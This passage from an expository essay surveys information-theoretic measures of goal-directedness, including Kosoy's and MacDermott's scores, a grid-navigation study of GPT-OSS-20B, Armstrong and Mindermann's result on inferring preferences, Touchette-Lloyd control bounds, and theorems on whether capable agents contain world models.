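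They also suggest penalizing devices for computing time, which gives the interpreter a large penalty. But their scheme doesn't penalize an agent's planning, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the goal's length, so that a utility function of length ℓ gets a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). They don't derive the factor of two, although whether something counts as an agent could depend on it.

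### Goals that are simpler than any way to achieve them

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares the length of the goal with the length of the simplest policy that would achieve it equally well. Write K for the length of the shortest program that specifies something. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least k if there are a utility function u and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ with at least the same expected utility satisfies

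K(π′) ≥ K(u) + D(ζ) + k.

D(ζ) penalizes contrived beliefs by measuring how far ζ is from a standard prior that favours simple environments. Without this penalty, one could rationalize any behaviour by supposing that the agent expects a catastrophe if it does anything else.

A wrapper, meaning a utility function that rewards exactly what a policy does, gives a score k near zero because it is about as long as the policy. A policy that always goes left also scores near zero whatever its goal, because it is itself one of the π′ and takes only a few bits. A high score requires a short goal that is hard for any short policy to achieve. If u takes 20 bits, ζ takes 10, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 100, then k is 100 − 20 − 10 = 70. For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, the score is essentially Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, with policies in place of outcomes and more weight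 on simple policies.

However, a program that explicitly searches for the best action is short, because it consists of the goal, the beliefs and a search routine. The most obvious optimizers may therefore score badly if complexity is measured by length alone. Kosoy's bounded version also counts computing time and memory towards a policy's complexity. It uses the logarithm of the time, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing the n bits into the program. A chess program that searches every line of play then counts as complex, although its code is short. The result depends on the weights given to time and memory.

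Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, lists a later version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, as a direction for research. It is intended for an "agent detector" that would take a hypothesis about the universe and pick out the computations that are agents. An AI system could use the detector to find its user and learn what the user wants. Kosoy warns that the detector's threshold would have to be chosen carefully, in case there is another agent in the room besides the user.

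### Predicting choices from a goal

The measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which compares predictions from a utility function u with random guessing, has no charge for the goal:

score(u) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(choice) − log(1/number of options))].

Here π_β is the soft policy from maximum-entropy control, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over its actual behaviour. In the paper's main example, a mouse can walk towards a piece of cheese or away from it. A mouse that walks towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does scores 1 bit.

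The system that makes 100 choices scores 53 bits if the gap in utility is always the same, which is the saving from the two-part code before subtracting the 20 bits for the goal. The rigged utility function would score 100 bits. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any such measure has to exclude utility functions that overfit. They do this by defining utility over chosen variables, such as the location of the cheese, and leaving out the actions. They mention a complexity penalty as an alternative.

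The score depends on which variables are chosen. Every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. If the system's goal involves a variable that nobody included, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.

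The researchers tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the agent must walk past a cliff to reach a goal while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They extended the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version, first with the true reward function and then with a utility function that a neural network fitted to the behaviour.

| Squares in the goal | True reward (nats) | Fitted utility (nats) |
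|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier task provides less evidence of a goal, because more policies do well at it by accident. The score for the true reward mostly falls for this reason, although it rises slightly at the end. The score for the fitted utility stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true reward does. So the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can be narrower than the one its designers gave it. (In the first row the fitted score should be at least as high as the true one. It is lower because the fitting method guarantees only a lower bound.)

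In another test, the agent took some actions at random. When 10% of its actions were random, the score was 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 nats for the fitted utility. Under the soft policy, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, which may be why it does so poorly at predicting an agent that errs at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that behaviour doesn't settle how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. Counting the bits needed to describe the goal partly answers the objection. If "cheese" takes 20 bits, "cheese before noon" takes 25, and every trial so far was in the morning, the two goals predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, but "cheese" gives a total description 5 bits shorter. Only a trial in the afternoon can show whether the mouse then loses interest. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that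 if there is no cheese in the maze, every behaviour scores zero. On MacDermott's interpretation this is correct, since such a maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese.

### Goals and mistakes

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for evidence inside the system as well as in its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through fully visible grids to a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular grids.

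When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

These mistakes have a pattern, so an observer could shorten the description of the model's behaviour by adding "and likes keys" to its goal. Keeping the goal unchanged and adding that the model wrongly expects keys to be useful would shorten it just as well. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so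 a move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may make sense given the model's map.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't separate goals from planning errors when behaviour is the only evidence. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, any rule that turns rewards into actions. A repairer who always breaks machines might want them broken and plan well, or want them working and plan exactly backwards. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few bits, so a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards, or a reward for doing exactly what the person does. They argue that a realistic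 account is longer than these because it has to specify the strength of each human bias. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that these can't come from observing behaviour.

### Which language?

The description length of a goal depends on the language used to state it. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the true account of a person's goals and biases is the single symbol 0. Their result therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a reward take few bits, and they note that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

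In the example with 100 choices, a language in which the utility function takes 60 bits instead of 20 brings the total to 107 bits, so the goal no longer saves anything. With 1,000 choices at the same accuracy, the language hardly matters, because the goal saves 471 bits in that language and 511 in the other.

More data helps only when the rival explanations predict different behaviour. A rule predicts the same choices as that rule expressed as a utility function, and a reward function with its planner predicts the same choices as the negated reward function with the opposite planner. The difference in length within each pair stays at the same few bits whether there are 100 observed choices or a million, and changing the description language can reverse which explanation is shorter.

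## Has the information-theoretic form produced new theorems?

So far, the description-length form has suggested theorems to look for but has contributed little to their proofs. The most relevant result about information and control predates johnswentworth's post by about twenty years, and recent theorems about world models use probabilities of success instead of code lengths.

### What johnswentworth hoped to prove

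A coherence theorem shows that an agent acts like an expected utility maximizer if it avoids a certain kind of waste, such as a series of trades that costs it money and gains it nothing. Such theorems need a resource, usually money, to measure the waste. johnswentworth guessed that there are coherence theorems stated purely in terms of information. Negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, might then replace money as a universal resource.

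In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth explains why the existing theorems don't satisfy him. A financial market can be impossible to exploit even though it doesn't maximize expected utility. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one stock for the other depends on the path they took, because some paths leave more of the wealth with traders who like Apple. The usual theorems implicitly assume that preferences don't depend on the path.

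He also wanted theorems about what is inside an optimizer. In *Selection Theorems*, he uses that name for results about which kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favour. Thomas Kwa, a commenter on the 2021 post, described the ultimate goal of its series as a selection theorem. It would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very likely contains a model of the world and a search process.

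Kwa offered a $5,000 bounty to anyone who stated such a theorem precisely and proved it before johnswentworth did. A disproof would also count if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement, and partial contributions would earn part of the money. The bounty was to shrink to zero over about a year. When someone later asked about it, Kwa had heard that it might move to Superlinear, a platform for prizes, but didn't know whether or when. The discussion contains no proof and no record of an award.

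### How much entropy can information remove?

Touchette and Lloyd showed in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999) that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one additional bit. They gave a new proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2001).

Let X be the system's state at the start, A the controller's action and Y the state afterwards. A blind controller chooses A without any information about X. Then

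H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make the switch's position more predictable, so B = 0. A controller that looks first can flip the switch whenever it is at 1, so that the switch always ends at 0. This controller gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gathers 0.53 bits and removes the same amount of entropy.

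The proof groups the cases by action. When the controller flips the switch, it does exactly what a blind controller that always flips would do, but from a different starting distribution, the one for switches it chooses to flip. Within each group, entropy therefore falls by at most B. Averaging over the groups gives

H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.

H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information, so the theorem follows.

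We need B because some systems become more predictable without any help. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl loses entropy even if nobody observes it. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares earplugs, which block sound without any information about it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which have to measure the sound to cancel it.

The same post describes a game where a computer picks a random five-bit string and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A blind player can remove at most one bit of entropy, which happens when the computer's string is equally likely to be 00000 or the player's guess. The table shows what an observer could infer from the entropy reduction alone if all 32 strings are equally likely.

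| Bits the player sees | Entropy reduction | Information the theorem implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 bits | None |
| 1 | 0.15 bits | None |
| 2 | 0.36 bits | None |
| 3 | 0.89 bits | None |
| 4 | 2.17 bits | At least 1.17 bits |
| 5 | 5 bits | At least 4 bits |

The fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total reduction, and the first four bits removed less than they could have. Low entropy can be evidence of information, but it is often weak evidence. *Proof Explained*, a sequel to the post, improves the inference by changing the starting distribution. If the string always ends in 1, a player who sees the first four bits always guesses correctly and removes four bits of entropy, which implies at least three bits of information.

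### Why the bound is useless for utility

Since expected utility is negative expected code length, one can replace entropy in the theorem with expected code length under the goal distribution g. The resulting inequality is true, but it would also hold without the information term.

Expected utility is a weighted average over every combination of starting state and action, so no controller's average gain can exceed the largest expected gain of any single combination. A blind controller achieves that gain if it starts in that state and always takes that action. So B is at least as large as the gain of any controller, however much it observes. This argument fails for entropy, which isn't an average of fixed values for the states. The switch has zero entropy when its position is certain, but one bit when both positions are equally likely.

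Suppose the switch is worth one unit of utility at 0 and nothing at 1. From a random start, a controller that looks first raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1, which saves 0.5β bits. If the switch is certain to start at 1, a controller that always flips it saves β bits without looking. An observer can't infer from these two savings that the first controller looked.

*Proof Explained* shows that the theorem is false for entropy if both controllers are compared from the same starting distribution, which would be the more natural comparison. In a variant of the guessing game, a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. If the computer's string is one of the 16 that end in 1, a player who sees the first four bits removes all four bits of entropy, while the best blind player increases the entropy by 0.95 bits. Four bits of information therefore give an advantage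 of 4.95 bits.

The same comparison fails for code length because the advantage of looking at the switch grows with β. Looking provides one bit of information, but its advantage over not looking is 0.5β bits, which is five bits if β is 10.

*Proof Explained* lists an expected-utility version as further work. We can get a simple one by leaving β out. Compare a controller with a blind one that takes the same actions equally often but ignores the state. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities, Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how far two distributions can differ, gives

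advantage in expected utility ≤ R √(0.35 × I(X;A)).

With one bit of information, the advantage can be at most 0.59R, and in the switch example it is 0.5R. The bound is often much looser. The repairer's examination of the frame raises expected utility by 0.4. The formula implies that this takes at least 0.12 bits of information, but the examination takes 0.97 bits. The proof also works directly with utilities, so it doesn't need a goal distribution.

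*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) credits Delvenne and Sandberg (2013) with an earlier suggestion for extending the original theorem to more general cost functions.

A 2026 theorem uses goal distributions and keeps the starting distribution fixed. It measures failure by the KL divergence of the actual results from the goal. If an agent reaches its goal exactly, its actions must carry at least as much information as the best blind policy's divergence from the goal. For agents that only come close, the bound has a correction term.

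For example, suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and the goal is to go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. The best blind policy takes an umbrella half the time, which puts it one bit from the goal, so an agent that always meets the goal needs at least one bit of information about the weather. If staying at home is also an option, Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't show that the agent needs any information, because a blind agent could make the result certain by always staying at home.

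This result comes closest to a new theorem from the information-theoretic form, since it was partly motivated by splitting expected code length into entropy and KL divergence. But it concerns matching a distribution rather than maximizing utility, and its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction, from g to p.

### A toy coherence theorem

johnswentworth and David Lorell have published a small coherence theorem, but it contains no information theory. An agent acts for a fixed number of steps in a world where every action has a certain result, and utility depends only on the final state. If the agent ends in one state when it could have reached another, the first must be at least as good as the second. Some policies imply in this way that every final state is at least as good as every other. Such a policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good.

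Suppose a repairer can make a machine working, limping or broken on any day, but always leaves it as it is. Leaving a working machine alone maximizes utility only if "working" is at least as good as the other two conditions, and the same reasoning applies to limping and broken machines. So leaving every machine alone maximizes utility only if the repairer is indifferent between all three conditions.

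The theorem therefore makes precise the earlier point that not every behaviour maximizes a utility function over final states. We can't show this from a single run. If we only see the repairer leave a broken machine alone, we can assign "broken" the highest utility. We need to know what the repairer would do with other machines to find the inconsistency.

One reader objected that the theorem assumes what a coherence theorem should derive, namely that outcomes have utilities and that the agent is trying to maximize them. johnswentworth replied that the theorem has a different purpose. The description-length post doesn't require an optimizer, whereas the toy theorem starts from utilities over distant states and concerns when a system's policy could be optimizing them. The reader accepted this.

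I think the objection is right that the theorem gives a test for whether a policy fits any utility function over final states, but no reason to expect agents to pass it. An agent could fail the test without losing money, negentropy or any other resource, so the theorem doesn't provide the informational account of waste that johnswentworth hoped for.

### Must capable agents contain world models?

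The strongest recent results start from success at many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that observes the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities don't change. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible. They prove that one can then calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

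√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true probability of the transition.

The proof gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. To find out how often overhauls work, for example, we could ask a repairer, for each k, to commit either to at most k successes in 100 overhauls or to more than k. A good repairer picks whichever is more probable, so we can estimate the success rate from the k at which the choice changes. If the true rate is 0.6 and n is 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one with half the best possible chance of success.

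In an experiment, a simplified method recovered probabilities from agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These probabilities were accurate on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

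In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) presents the results as selection theorems in johnswentworth's sense and weakens the assumptions. The agent may randomize its choices, and it only has to do well on average over a set of test goals. Suppose one bet succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible success rate. If it loses at most 7.5%, it must pick the better bet at least 90% of the time, so an observer can tell from its choices which result is more likely.

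Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the full state, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Such an agent needs a memory that distinguishes between histories whose differences matter to the tests. Tests that fall into separate blocks also favour modular internal information. In the 2022 interview, johnswentworth asked when selection produces modularity, and thought researchers still lacked the right concepts to answer.

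These theorems establish part of what Kwa's bounty asked for, but from a different premise. Success at many goals requires information about how the world works, while steering the world towards one target may not. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at 20 degrees with a single rule. Richens and colleagues also note that their result shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The part of Kwa's conclusion about a search process therefore remains unproved.

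Neither argument uses the code-length form. Nayebi and Richens et al. both measure performance by the probability of achieving a goal, and they learn about the environment by changing the goal. The identity, by contrast, rewrites a single utility function as a single code. An agent could minimize expected length under that code by following a fixed list of actions that someone else worked out in advance.
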